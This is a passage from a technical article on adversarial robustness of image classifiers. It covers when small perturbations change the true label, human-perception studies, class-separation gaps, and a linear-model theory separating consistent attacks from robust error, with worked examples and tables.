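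These figures follow almost directly from the certificate. People switched to a new label on 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that always keeps the original label is wrong on about that many. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the same output for every image within the budget, so the model must misclassify the images that people read as a different digit.

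Ordinary adversarial training has a similar effect. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, the models trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. This is surprising because robustness barely extends past the training budget. A model trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under ordinary attacks at 0.3, but only 7% at 0.4. The unwanted invariance extends further. A model trained at 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

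Training can produce such models without hurting their ordinary accuracy, partly because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits, so the images that would expose the problem hardly ever occur in it. The dataset also contains misleading clues. For example, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good predictor of 8s in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4, but it is presumably a poor predictor of 8s in general.

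Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a small mathematical example. The true label is the sign of x1, which is either +1/2 or −1/2, so a perturbation slightly larger than 1/2 can change it. A second coordinate, x2, is either +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the tidied dataset it matches the label on, say, 99% of inputs. A model that outputs the sign of x2 then has 99% accuracy, even against perturbations of 0.99, so its robust error is 1%. Yet an attacker allowed perturbations of that size can make the model wrong on every input by changing the true label instead of the model's output.

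### When small changes move people

Small perturbations can also change the true label of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19, a size at which random noise is imperceptible. Any dataset with small objects allows such replacements, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

A perturbation can also change what people see without pasting in a new object. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used neural networks to design perturbations of ImageNet photographs, and 119 people sorted the perturbed images into nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise with a norm below 30 does not disturb people's judgement.

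Perturbations made using an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers at a perturbation budget of 30 no longer named the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category under the same budget did not have this effect.

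So a single budget covers perturbations that fool an ordinary network while people still see a dog, and others that make most people report something else. The size of the norm doesn't separate the two kinds. For example, brightening every pixel of one of these photographs by a fifth of its range gives an ℓ2 norm of about 78, but the photograph still shows a dog. Small perturbations can even strengthen the original label. *L-WISE* (2024) used them to make images clearer examples of their own category for human viewers.

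These results don't show that the usual budgets for ImageNet are unsafe. Gaziv and colleagues used a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a tenth of the budget at which people changed 90% of their answers. Viewers also saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and had to pick one of nine categories, although viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Smaller perturbations shift people's judgement without changing the label they choose. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) capped changes in brightness at between 2 and 16 levels out of 255. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, and had to choose which looked more like a cat. With unlimited time and a perturbation of only 2 levels, they picked the version the networks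 favoured 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to make the images picked that version 85.3% of the time.

Even at 16 levels, people made few errors when they had to name the object in a single image, so the true label, in the sense of the most likely answer, stayed the same. The full distribution of answers may have changed, since a slight pull toward "cat" suggests that the evidence for each class shifted a little. An evaluator who uses the strict definition of consistency, under which every label's probability must stay the same, therefore could not assume that these perturbations are consistent.

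Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, however, found that people's answers on adversarial images matched the networks' only weakly. The match fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer. This fits the finding of Gaziv and colleagues that most perturbations from ordinary networks don't change people's answers. An evaluator therefore can't substitute a second network for a human labeller without checking that the two agree.

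Adversarially trained networks aren't a reliable substitute for human judgment either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time on pictures designed around it. The design guarantees that average, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This shows that robust models' class boundaries differ from people's, but not how often a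 label changes within a given perturbation budget, because the pictures aren't small perturbations of photographs.

### What an attacker has to preserve

Security is a common reason for requiring changes to be small or invisible. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. Attackers often benefit from subtle changes but can usually succeed without them.

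In many cases, attackers have to preserve the content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. The viewers want the attack to work, so they will put up with heavy cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight. The stream still shows the same match, so these attacks are consistent in the everyday sense, even though the perturbations far exceed any normal budget. Malware authors have even more freedom, because they can rewrite a program however they like if it still does its damage.

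Some attacks have no original input. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The attack succeeds whenever the phone accepts a face that isn't the owner's, and the distinction between consistent and inconsistent attacks doesn't apply.

Attackers may also be willing to change the true label. Research papers often use the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, with less effort and no knowledge of machine learning. A classifier that then reports no visible stop sign is right about the image, but the car may still drive through the junction. Testing only consistent attacks can reveal faults in the classifier but can't show that the car is safe.

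### The case for norm budgets

Norm budgets still have advantages. Checking whether a perturbation stays within ε takes one line of code and no human judges. Results at the same ε are comparable, so public leaderboards can rank models by them. A precise rule also makes claims easier to refute. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. They reasonably see this as a sign of how hard robustness is to measure, but the corrections were convincing partly because both sides agreed on which perturbations were allowed.

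A better measure of distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the ground truth if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, by giving each input the label of its nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

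No budget is right for every purpose when some harmless changes are larger than a change that alters the true label. Suppose the nearest input with a different true label is 0.3 away from x, while some harmless changes to x have size 0.5. A model that is robust only up to 0.3 may still fail on those harmless changes, but one that is robust up to 0.5 has to misclassify the input at 0.3. Evaluators only need a budget small enough that no perturbation within it changes the true label, and a crude norm can provide that if the classes lie far enough apart.

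### Measuring the gap between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). For every image, they used the ℓ∞ norm to find the nearest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest gap between test and training images | Smallest gap within the training set | Usual ε |
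|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The smallest gap is at least three times the usual budget in every dataset. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had to set aside a handful of bad examples, such as identical images with different labels.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It gives each input the label of the closest class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the output stays the same. They conclude that real networks lose accuracy as they gain robustness because of how people train them, not because of the data. Their results are good evidence against the idea that overlapping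 classes make robust classification impossible on these benchmarks.

A measured gap between the classes doesn't show that the true label stays the same throughout it. The measurements cover only images in the dataset, while an attacker produces images outside it. The true boundary also doesn't have to lie halfway between the classes. Suppose the boundary in the plane is the line x = 0, with a minus point at (−1, 0) and a plus point at (0.05, 0). The points are 1.05 apart, so half the gap is 0.525, but a push of just over 0.05 can change the plus point's true label.

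Measuring the gap between images of different classes can show that a perturbation budget is too large, but it can't prove that a budget is safe. The midpoint between two such images can't have both labels, so at least one of the images can lose its label within half the gap. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest gap is 0.106, or 27/255. If the recorded labels are right, at least one training image can lose its label within that distance. Tramèr and colleagues mention two defences that aimed for robustness on CIFAR-10 at 32/255, which exceeds it.

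On MNIST, a perturbation can change the true label even when it is smaller than half the smallest gap between classes in the training set. Half that gap is about 0.37, but with a budget of 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people gave to 21% of digits with an automated attack and 26% by hand. The ℓ∞ norm records only the largest difference at any single pixel, so two digits count as far apart if one has ink where the other is blank. But an attacker can make people read a different digit by fading the old strokes and darkening the new ones, each by less than half the pixel range. The classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues would still give the old label, because the nearest training images still belong to the old class.

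Yang and colleagues say that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the underlying distribution. They argue that images close to another class are at least rare, since none appear in the test sets. That is reasonable for ordinary test images, but an attacker can seek out the rare ones. Good separation doesn't even guarantee that new test images are easy to classify. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can lie far from every other class but also far from the rest of its own.

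Some evaluators use the gap to choose their test budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets it at half the smallest distance between classes, and makes clear that this value does not depend on which changes people can see. The rule gives each dataset a reproducible budget, and no two recorded images from different classes are close enough to conflict with it. But it would have allowed the altered MNIST digits at 0.3, and only showing those digits to people revealed that their labels had changed.

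## Testing whether a consistent attack exists on a linear classifier

When both the ground truth and the model are linear, an evaluator can tell whether a consistent attack exists at a given input without running one. Vilucchio and colleagues derive the test for the strict definition, under which the target score must not change. Because the test uses the ground truth's weights, it works for simulations but not for photographs. It still shows which property of a model makes consistent attacks possible.

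### From two requirements to one inequality

The ground truth has weights w* and the model has weights ŵ. An input x has target score w*·x and model score ŵ·x, and the model outputs the sign of its score. In a two-dimensional example, w* = (1, 0) and ŵ = (1, 1).

A perturbation δ changes the target score by w*·δ. The score stays the same only if this is zero, which means δ is perpendicular to w*, whatever the input. In d dimensions, the allowed perturbations form a subspace of dimension d − 1.

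The attacker also has to change the model's label. The perturbation shifts the model's score by ŵ·δ, so this shift must have the opposite sign to ŵ·x and a magnitude larger than |ŵ·x|, the model's *margin* at x. The attacker can always get the right sign, because −δ is allowed whenever δ is. A consistent attack therefore exists whenever |ŵ·δ| is larger than the margin for some allowed δ.

To find the largest shift, split the model's weights into a multiple of w* and a remainder ŵ⊥ at right angles to it:

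ŵ = c·w* + ŵ⊥, where c = (w*·ŵ) / (w*·w*).

The part of ŵ parallel to w* doesn't contribute to the shift, because w*·δ = 0, so ŵ·δ = ŵ⊥·δ. The attacker can use only ŵ⊥, the part of the model's weight vector not shared with the ground truth. If ŵ⊥ is zero, no such δ can change the model's prediction, whatever the budget. In the plane example, ŵ⊥ = (0, 1), which is the model's weight on the irrelevant coordinate.

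Under an ℓ2 budget, the best choice is to spend all of ε along the line of ŵ⊥, which shifts the score by ε‖ŵ⊥‖2. So a consistent ℓ2 attack exists if and only if

ε‖ŵ⊥‖2 ≥ |ŵ·x|.

When the two sides are equal, the score lands exactly on zero, and the result depends on how the model breaks ties.

Donhauser and colleagues had used the same split for regression, where the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference from w*·x. Suppose w* = (1, 0) and the inputs are standard normal. A model with weights (2, 0) doubles the right answer, and one with weights (1, 1) adds an irrelevant coordinate to it. Both have an average squared error of 1. According to Donhauser and colleagues' formula, consistent ℓ2 attacks with ε = 1 leave the first model's error at 1 but raise the second's to about 3.6. This is because a consistent attack can change only the second coordinate, which the first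 model ignores.

### Budgets in other norms

Proposition 3.2 of Vilucchio and colleagues covers any ℓq norm. A consistent attack with ‖δ‖q ≤ ε exists at x if and only if

ε · D ≥ |ŵ·x|, where D = the minimum over μ of ‖ŵ⊥ − μw*‖q*.

Here q* satisfies 1/q + 1/q* = 1, and the ℓq* norm is called the *dual* of the ℓq norm. Among perturbations δ with ‖δ‖q ≤ ε, the largest shift w·δ in the linear score is ε‖w‖q*. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so the largest shift under an ℓ∞ limit is ε‖w‖1, which is the shift the fast gradient sign method produces on a linear model.

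The minimum over μ accounts for the requirement that δ be at right angles to w*. Since w*·δ = 0 for every allowed δ, subtracting a multiple of w* from ŵ⊥ does not change the shift that δ produces. The shift is therefore at most ε‖ŵ⊥ − μw*‖q* for every μ, and so at most the minimum of these bounds. By a standard result in convex analysis, some allowed perturbation reaches this minimum.

For ℓ2 attacks the minimum is at μ = 0, so D is ‖ŵ⊥‖2, but in other norms D can be smaller than the norm of ŵ⊥. Suppose the ground truth has weights (3, 1), ŵ⊥ = (1, −3), and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Moving both coordinates as far as possible, by (ε, −ε), would shift the model's score by 4ε, but it would also shift the target score by 2ε. If the target score must stay fixed, the attacker can do no better than (ε/3, −ε), which shifts the model's score by 10ε/3. The formula gives the same answer, because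 at μ = 1/3 the vector ŵ⊥ − μw* is (0, −10/3), which has ℓ1 norm 10/3, and no other μ gives a smaller one.

Since ŵ and ŵ⊥ differ only by a multiple of w*, D is also the distance from the model's weights ŵ to the nearest multiple of w*. An evaluator can compute D directly from ŵ and the direction of w*. The length of w* doesn't matter.

An unrestricted attacker doesn't have to respect the right-angle condition, so an attack exists if and only if

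ε‖ŵ‖q* ≥ |ŵ·x|.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same condition using a radius equal to the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. No perturbation within this radius changes the model's label. D can't exceed ‖ŵ‖q* because zero is one of the multiples of w*, so the consistent condition is at least as hard to meet as the unrestricted one. The unrestricted condition doesn't contain w*, so two models with the same weights get the same result from it even if one is perfect for its task and the other is useless.

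### Three thresholds at one point

At the point (0.2, 0.5), the model's margin is 0.7. Since ‖ŵ⊥‖2 = 1, a consistent ℓ2 attack needs a budget of 0.7. The full weight vector has length √2, so an unrestricted attack needs only 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. The table also gives the budget for an attack that may change the target score but not the true label.

| Attack | ℓ2 budget needed | Cheapest perturbation | End |
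|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.495 | (−0.35, −0.35) | (−0.15, 0.15) |
| Label-preserving | 0.539 | (−0.2, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Score-preserving | 0.700 | (0, −0.7) | (0.2, −0.2) |

Each perturbation ends exactly on the model's boundary, so an attacker needs a slightly larger one to cross it. The smallest label-preserving attack moves the input toward the origin, where the two boundaries cross, and passes just to the right of it.

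Suppose the budget is 0.6. The unrestricted attack that lowers the model's score the most is about (−0.42, −0.42). It moves the input to (−0.22, 0.08), where the model outputs minus. But the input has also crossed the true boundary, so minus is now the correct label.

No score-preserving attack fits this budget, but a label-preserving one does. The perturbation (−0.19, −0.52) has length 0.55 and moves the input to (0.01, −0.02), where the true label is still plus but the model outputs minus.

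Another textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), gives conditions for adversarial examples when the ground truth and the model are both linear. They exist if x is farther from the true boundary than from the model's, because the attacker can take the shortest route across the model's boundary and stop before reaching the true one. For example, the point (1, −0.2) is 1 from the true boundary and 0.57 from the model's. The point (0.2, 0.5) is closer to the true boundary, at 0.2, than to the model's, at 0.495. According to the textbook, adversarial examples can still exist in such cases if the angle between the two weight vectors is large. Here the angle is 45 degrees, which is large enough for the attacker to cross only the model's boundary by moving in a direction other than the shortest route.

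### The share of inputs open to attack

The inputs open to a consistent attack are those whose margin is at most εD, so they form a strip around the model's boundary. To find the share of inputs in the strip, an evaluator needs to know how the inputs are distributed. Suppose they are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The model's score ŵ·x is then also Gaussian, with standard deviation √(ŵᵀΣŵ). Corollary 3.5 of Vilucchio and colleagues follows directly:

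P(a consistent attack exists) = 2Φ( εD / √(ŵᵀΣŵ) ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Replacing D by ‖ŵ‖q* gives the probability for unrestricted attacks.

For standard normal inputs in the plane, Σ is the identity matrix and the score has standard deviation √2. For ℓ2 attacks with ε = 1, the consistent probability is 2Φ(1/√2) − 1, or about 0.52, and the unrestricted probability is 2Φ(√2/√2) − 1 = 2Φ(1) − 1, or about 0.68. These are probabilities that some perturbation changes the model's output. They are not error rates, because they include inputs that the model already misclassified.

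The unrestricted result of 0.68 is the same for every linear model, because with these inputs and ℓ2 attacks, the length of ŵ cancels. The consistent probability depends on the angle θ between ŵ and w*, since D/‖ŵ‖2 = sin θ:

| Angle between model and ground truth | Consistent attack exists | Unrestricted attack exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 68% |
| 10° | 14% | 68% |
| 45° | 52% | 68% |
| 90° | 68% | 68% |

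Counting the inputs vulnerable to unrestricted attacks doesn't distinguish the perfect model in the first row from the model in the last row, whose outputs are unrelated to the true labels.

### Why high dimension makes attacks common

Vilucchio and colleagues then set Σ to the identity matrix divided by d. Every coordinate has variance 1/d, so an input has length close to 1 whatever the dimension. For ℓ2 attacks the formula becomes

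P = 2Φ( ε√d · √(1 − m²) ) − 1,

where m is the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w*. The factor √d makes the probability rise quickly with dimension. At ε = 0.1, about a tenth of an input's length, the results are as follows.

| Dimension d | m = 0.5 | m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 4% |
| 100 | 61% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 34% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 84% |

In 10,000 dimensions, a consistent attack exists for most inputs even when the model is within about 8 degrees of the ground truth (m = 0.99). For any fixed ε and any norm with q > 1, the probability that such an attack exists for a typical imperfect model tends to 1 as the dimension d grows.

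In d dimensions, a random input of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction. The model's score depends on a single direction, so a typical input lies about 1/√d from the model's boundary, while the attacker can put the whole perturbation into that direction. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a similar argument and calls high dimension a "potential cause" of adversarial examples.

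For ℓ2 attacks, this effect comes entirely from measuring the budget against the length of the whole input. If every coordinate has variance 1 instead, inputs have length about √d, and a fixed ℓ2 budget gives the same probability in every dimension. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the probability can still grow with dimension, because small changes to many coordinates add up. Suppose a model has weight 1 on the one relevant coordinate and irrelevant weights whose squares add up to 1, so that the angle is 45 degrees. With unit-variance inputs and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a consistent attack exists on about 6% of inputs if all the irrelevant weight is on one coordinate. If the model spreads that weight over 10,000 coordinates at 0.01 each, D rises from 1 to 100, and a consistent attack exists on nearly every input. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that sparse models, which use few coordinates, can be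 much less vulnerable.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments on neural networks in which adversarial examples also become easier to construct as the input dimension rises. Causing a particular wrong label takes only a slightly larger perturbation than causing any wrong label, and this gap narrows in higher dimensions. The study leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry combined with the data distribution, or the architecture of the networks. The linear formula is a reason to suspect geometry, but it can't establish the cause for networks.

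### Why the theory uses a shrinking budget

A probability that is always close to one is of little use for comparing models, so Vilucchio and colleagues study trained models in the high-dimensional limit with a budget that shrinks as the dimension grows. They set ε = ε̃·d^(−1/q*) and hold ε̃ fixed. For ℓ2 attacks, this makes ε proportional to 1/√d, the typical distance from an input to the boundary, and for ℓ∞ attacks, to 1/d. If the budget shrank faster, attacks would stop working in the limit, and if it shrank more slowly, they would succeed almost everywhere.

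This scaling is a mathematical choice that real attackers have no reason to follow, so anyone applying the theory to a real budget has to convert the budget first. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 on inputs of length 1 corresponds to ε̃ = 1 in 100 dimensions but to ε̃ = 10 in 10,000, so a result for ε̃ = 1 describes a much weaker attack in 10,000 dimensions than in 100.

### Directions in which the data barely vary

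The inputs so far have varied equally in all directions. Suppose instead that in the plane x1 has variance 1 and x2 has some other variance v. The model still has weights (1, 1), so D is still 1, but the standard deviation of the score is now √(1 + v). With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the probabilities are:

| Variance of x2 | Clean error | Consistent attack exists |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 52% |
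| 0.01 | 3% | 68% |

The model in the last row looks best on ordinary data because x2 hardly varies, so the wrong weight on x2 rarely matters. But the attacker can move x2 by 1, which is ten of its standard deviations, and this changes the model's score by the full weight on x2. As with the always-zero coordinates in Suggala and colleagues' construction, this result assumes that the ground truth holds far outside the ordinary data.

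Vilucchio and colleagues prove a more general version for ℓ2 attacks. They assume that the i-th eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance along the data's i-th principal direction, is proportional to i^(−β), with β > 0. The ground truth lies along the first direction, where the data vary most. They compare two models with the same angle to the ground truth and the same length of ŵ⊥. One spreads ŵ⊥ evenly over directions 2 to k + 1, and the other spreads it evenly over all the remaining directions, called the tail. The tail model is always more vulnerable because its irrelevant weights add less to the spread of its scores, so more inputs lie close to its boundary.

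The difference can be modest. With k = 10, m = 0.5, β = 1 and d = 1,024, the argument of Φ is about 1.26 times as large for the tail model. At ε = 1, consistent attacks exist for about 12% of inputs instead of 9%. Both percentages are low because the variances add up to d, which makes the budget small compared with the inputs. When m is 0.1, the ratio rises to about 3.8, because the part of the model shared with the ground truth no longer accounts for most of the variation in the score.

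### A poor estimator or too little data

If consistent attacks exist because ŵ isn't aligned with w*, the remedy depends on the cause of the misalignment. Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish an algorithmic gap, where the training method makes poor use of the data, from a statistical gap, where no method could recover w* exactly from the available data.

Suppose the training labels in the plane narrow the true boundary's direction to a 6-degree range. A model in the middle of that range is off by at most 3 degrees, so with standard normal inputs and ε = 1, at most about 4% of inputs are open to consistent ℓ2 attack. For the model at 45 degrees, the figure is 52%. Nearly all of that model's vulnerability then comes from the training method, and changing the method could remove it without more data. The remaining few percent can't be reliably removed that way, because every direction in the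 6-degree range fits the labels equally well.

Vilucchio and colleagues call consistent attacks irreducible when the statistical gap can't close. Their claim applies to ground truths whose weights come from a continuous prior, a probability distribution over a continuous range of values. With such a prior, a finite set of labels leaves a range of possible weight vectors. If each weight could only be +1 or −1, there would be finitely many candidates, and enough examples could identify the right one. "Irreducible" refers to a given amount of data, since the range narrows and the attacks become rarer as examples accumulate.

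The claim also depends on the inputs. Gaussian inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the model's boundary, so any misalignment leaves some of them open to attack, however small the budget. If every input were at least a fixed distance from the boundary, a small enough misalignment would allow no consistent attack within a given budget, and exact recovery of w* would be unnecessary.

The statistical gap can be large even when a model predicts well. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a regression problem with one informative coordinate and d irrelevant ones. The irrelevant coordinates have variance 1, the informative one has variance γ, and the correct answer is the informative coordinate divided by its standard deviation. In one case, with γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 500 training examples, the best linear combination of those examples has about 1% of the test error of a model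 that always outputs zero. No linear method does better on average over the informative directions that fit the data.

Yet their formulas imply that an attacker who moves the irrelevant coordinates by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation each can shift this predictor's output by about 2.2 without changing the correct answer. The correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. Training on a hundred times as many examples (50,000) only reduces the shift from the same attack to about 0.22.

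## Measuring vulnerability apart from ordinary error and label noise

With two-dimensional standard normal inputs and an ℓ2 budget of 1, a consistent attack exists for 52% of inputs. This share includes inputs that the model already misclassifies, so an evaluator also has to compare the model's outputs with the labels to measure the harm attacks do.

### Three error measures

Vilucchio and colleagues make this comparison in three ways. As before, y is the label of the original input x, ŷ is the model's output and g is the target score. P is the share of inputs that meet the condition in brackets.

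Robust error: E_rob(ε) = P( some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y )

Consistent robust error: E_cns(ε) = P( some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) = g(x) gives ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y )

Consistent boundary error: E_bnd(ε) = P( ŷ(x) = y, and some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) = g(x) gives ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y )

Consistent robust error adds a condition on the perturbation, and consistent boundary error adds another on the model's output before the attack. Each extra condition can only remove inputs from the count. So for any model, ground truth and norm,

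0 ≤ E_bnd ≤ E_cns ≤ E_rob.

The gap between E_cns and E_bnd is the clean error. The zero perturbation, δ = 0, fits every budget and leaves the target score unchanged, so a consistent attacker may always choose it. If the model is wrong at x, doing nothing already satisfies the condition for E_cns. If the model is right at x, then x counts toward E_cns only if some consistent perturbation makes the model wrong, which is the condition for E_bnd. Adding the two cases gives

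E_cns(ε) = clean error + E_bnd(ε).

Robust error also includes some inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no consistent perturbation within the budget can spoil, although another perturbation can. That other perturbation must change the target score. If we call the share of these inputs the *remainder*, then

E_rob(ε) = clean error + E_bnd(ε) + remainder.

Five points from the plane show where each part comes from. All five have the true label plus, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.

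| Point | Model's score | Budget for a consistent attack | Budget for an unrestricted attack | Part of robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.5) | −0.2 | none needed | none needed | clean error |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | consistent boundary error |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.85 | remainder |
| (0.1, 1.1) | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.85 | remainder |
| (2, 1) | 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.12 | none |

### The size of each part

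To express each error as a share of all inputs, let M be the distance from x to the model's boundary, positive if the model classifies x correctly and negative if it doesn't. In the plane, M = sign(x1)·(x1 + x2)/√2. An unrestricted attacker can lower M by up to ε, and a consistent attacker by up to ε/√2. Clean error is therefore the probability that M < 0, consistent robust error is the probability that M < ε/√2, and robust error is the probability that M < ε.

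With standard normal inputs, this probability has a simple formula. Let v = sign(x1)·x2. Flipping the sign of a standard normal variable doesn't change its distribution, so v is standard normal and independent of x1. Then M = (|x1| + v)/√2, which is below s exactly when both (v + x1)/√2 and (v − x1)/√2 are below s. These are independent standard normal variables, so

P(M < s) = Φ(s)².

For ε = 1 this gives:

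| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | Φ(0)² | 0.250 |
| Consistent robust error | Φ(0.707)² | 0.578 |
| Robust error | Φ(1)² | 0.708 |
| Consistent boundary error | 0.578 − 0.250 | 0.328 |
| Remainder | 0.708 − 0.578 | 0.130 |

The model has a robust error of 71%, but consistent attacks spoil only 33% of all inputs, or 44% of those it originally classified correctly. The rest of the robust error comes from the 25% of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack and the 13% that it gets wrong only after a perturbation that changes the target score.

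The consistent and unrestricted errors come from the same function, Φ(s)², at different thresholds. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that this holds for any two linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, apart from degenerate cases:

E_cns(ε) = E_rob(ρε), where ρ = D/‖ŵ‖q*.

D again measures how much of the model's weight vector a consistent attacker can exploit. In the plane, ρ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, so limiting the attacker to consistent perturbations has the same effect as cutting an unrestricted attacker's budget by 29%. The paper also proves that E_cns is at least ρ times E_rob. Here that lower bound is 0.50, and the actual value of E_cns is 0.578.

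The value of the split is clearest when we compare several models. In the next table, the angle between the model's weights and the ground truth's varies, while ε stays at 1.

| Angle | Clean error | Consistent boundary error | Remainder | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10° | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.84 |

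A perfect model and one that is off by 10 degrees have the same robust error to three decimal places, but their consistent robust errors are 0 and about 0.15. The rest of the robust error shrinks as the model's alignment worsens, because clean error and consistent attacks account for more of the total.

Consistent boundary error is not enough to rank models either. A classifier that always outputs plus has no boundary error, but it is wrong on half the inputs. Consistent boundary error is also almost the same at 45 and 90 degrees, although the 90-degree model is no better than guessing. This happens because a model with a high clean error has fewer correct answers that an attack can change. Among the inputs that the model classified correctly, consistent attacks cause errors on 10% at 10 degrees, 44% at 45 degrees and 68% at 90 degrees.

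For trained linear models in high dimensions, Vilucchio and colleagues derive similar formulas that depend on two numbers, the length of the model's weight vector and its overlap with the ground-truth weight vector. They work out in full the case where any attacks used in training have an ℓ2 budget. In that case, ρ tends to the sine of the angle between the two weight vectors, whatever norm limits the attacker at test time. Simulations in 500 dimensions agreed well with the formulas. For a model trained without attacks on as many examples as there are dimensions, an ℓ2 attack needed a rescaled budget ε̃ of about 1 to flip half of the labels.

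Neural networks have no such formula, so an evaluator has to search for perturbations. In one experiment, Vilucchio and colleagues generated data from a known linear ground truth and attacked a small network with 50 gradient steps from each of five random starts. After every step, they projected the perturbation back onto the directions that leave the target score unchanged. A search can miss attacks, so the measured E_cns and E_rob are lower bounds on the true values. The measured remainder is the difference between these two bounds, so it can be too high or too low.

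### The remainder doesn't count label swaps

The remainder can include inputs on which the model was wrong to change its output, because a perturbation can change the target score without changing the true label. It should therefore not be read as the share of inputs on which the model was right to change its output. For example, (1, 0.2) and (0.1, 1.1) both belong to the remainder, and the perturbation (−0.62, −0.62), of length 0.88, flips the model's output at either one. It moves (1, 0.2) to (0.38, −0.42), where the true label is still plus and the model is wrong. It moves (0.1, 1.1) to (−0.52, 0.48), where the true label is minus and the model is right.

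At (0.1, 1.1), every attack within the budget changes the true label. The nearest place where the true label is plus and the model outputs minus is beside the origin, 1.10 away. A short calculation shows how common such points are:

| What the attacker needs | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model is already wrong | 0.250 |
| A perturbation that keeps the target score | 0.328 |
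| A perturbation that changes the score but can keep the label | 0.112 |
| A perturbation that changes the label | 0.018 |

In this example, robust error is 0.708 and consistent robust error is 0.578. The attacker has to change the true label for only about a seventh of the inputs that make up the difference. If the attacker may use any label-preserving perturbation, the error is 0.690. Robust error is therefore the better estimate of label-preserving vulnerability here, and consistent robust error underestimates it by 0.112.

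For the perfect model, however, the whole remainder of 0.683 comes from label swaps. A large remainder can therefore mean either that the model is fine and the budget is too large, or that the model has faults that the strict definition excludes. The evaluator has to check the true labels of the altered inputs to tell which.

The label-preserving adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues excludes inputs that the model already misclassifies. In the plane, this risk is 0.328 + 0.112 = 0.440.

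### The older split into natural and boundary error

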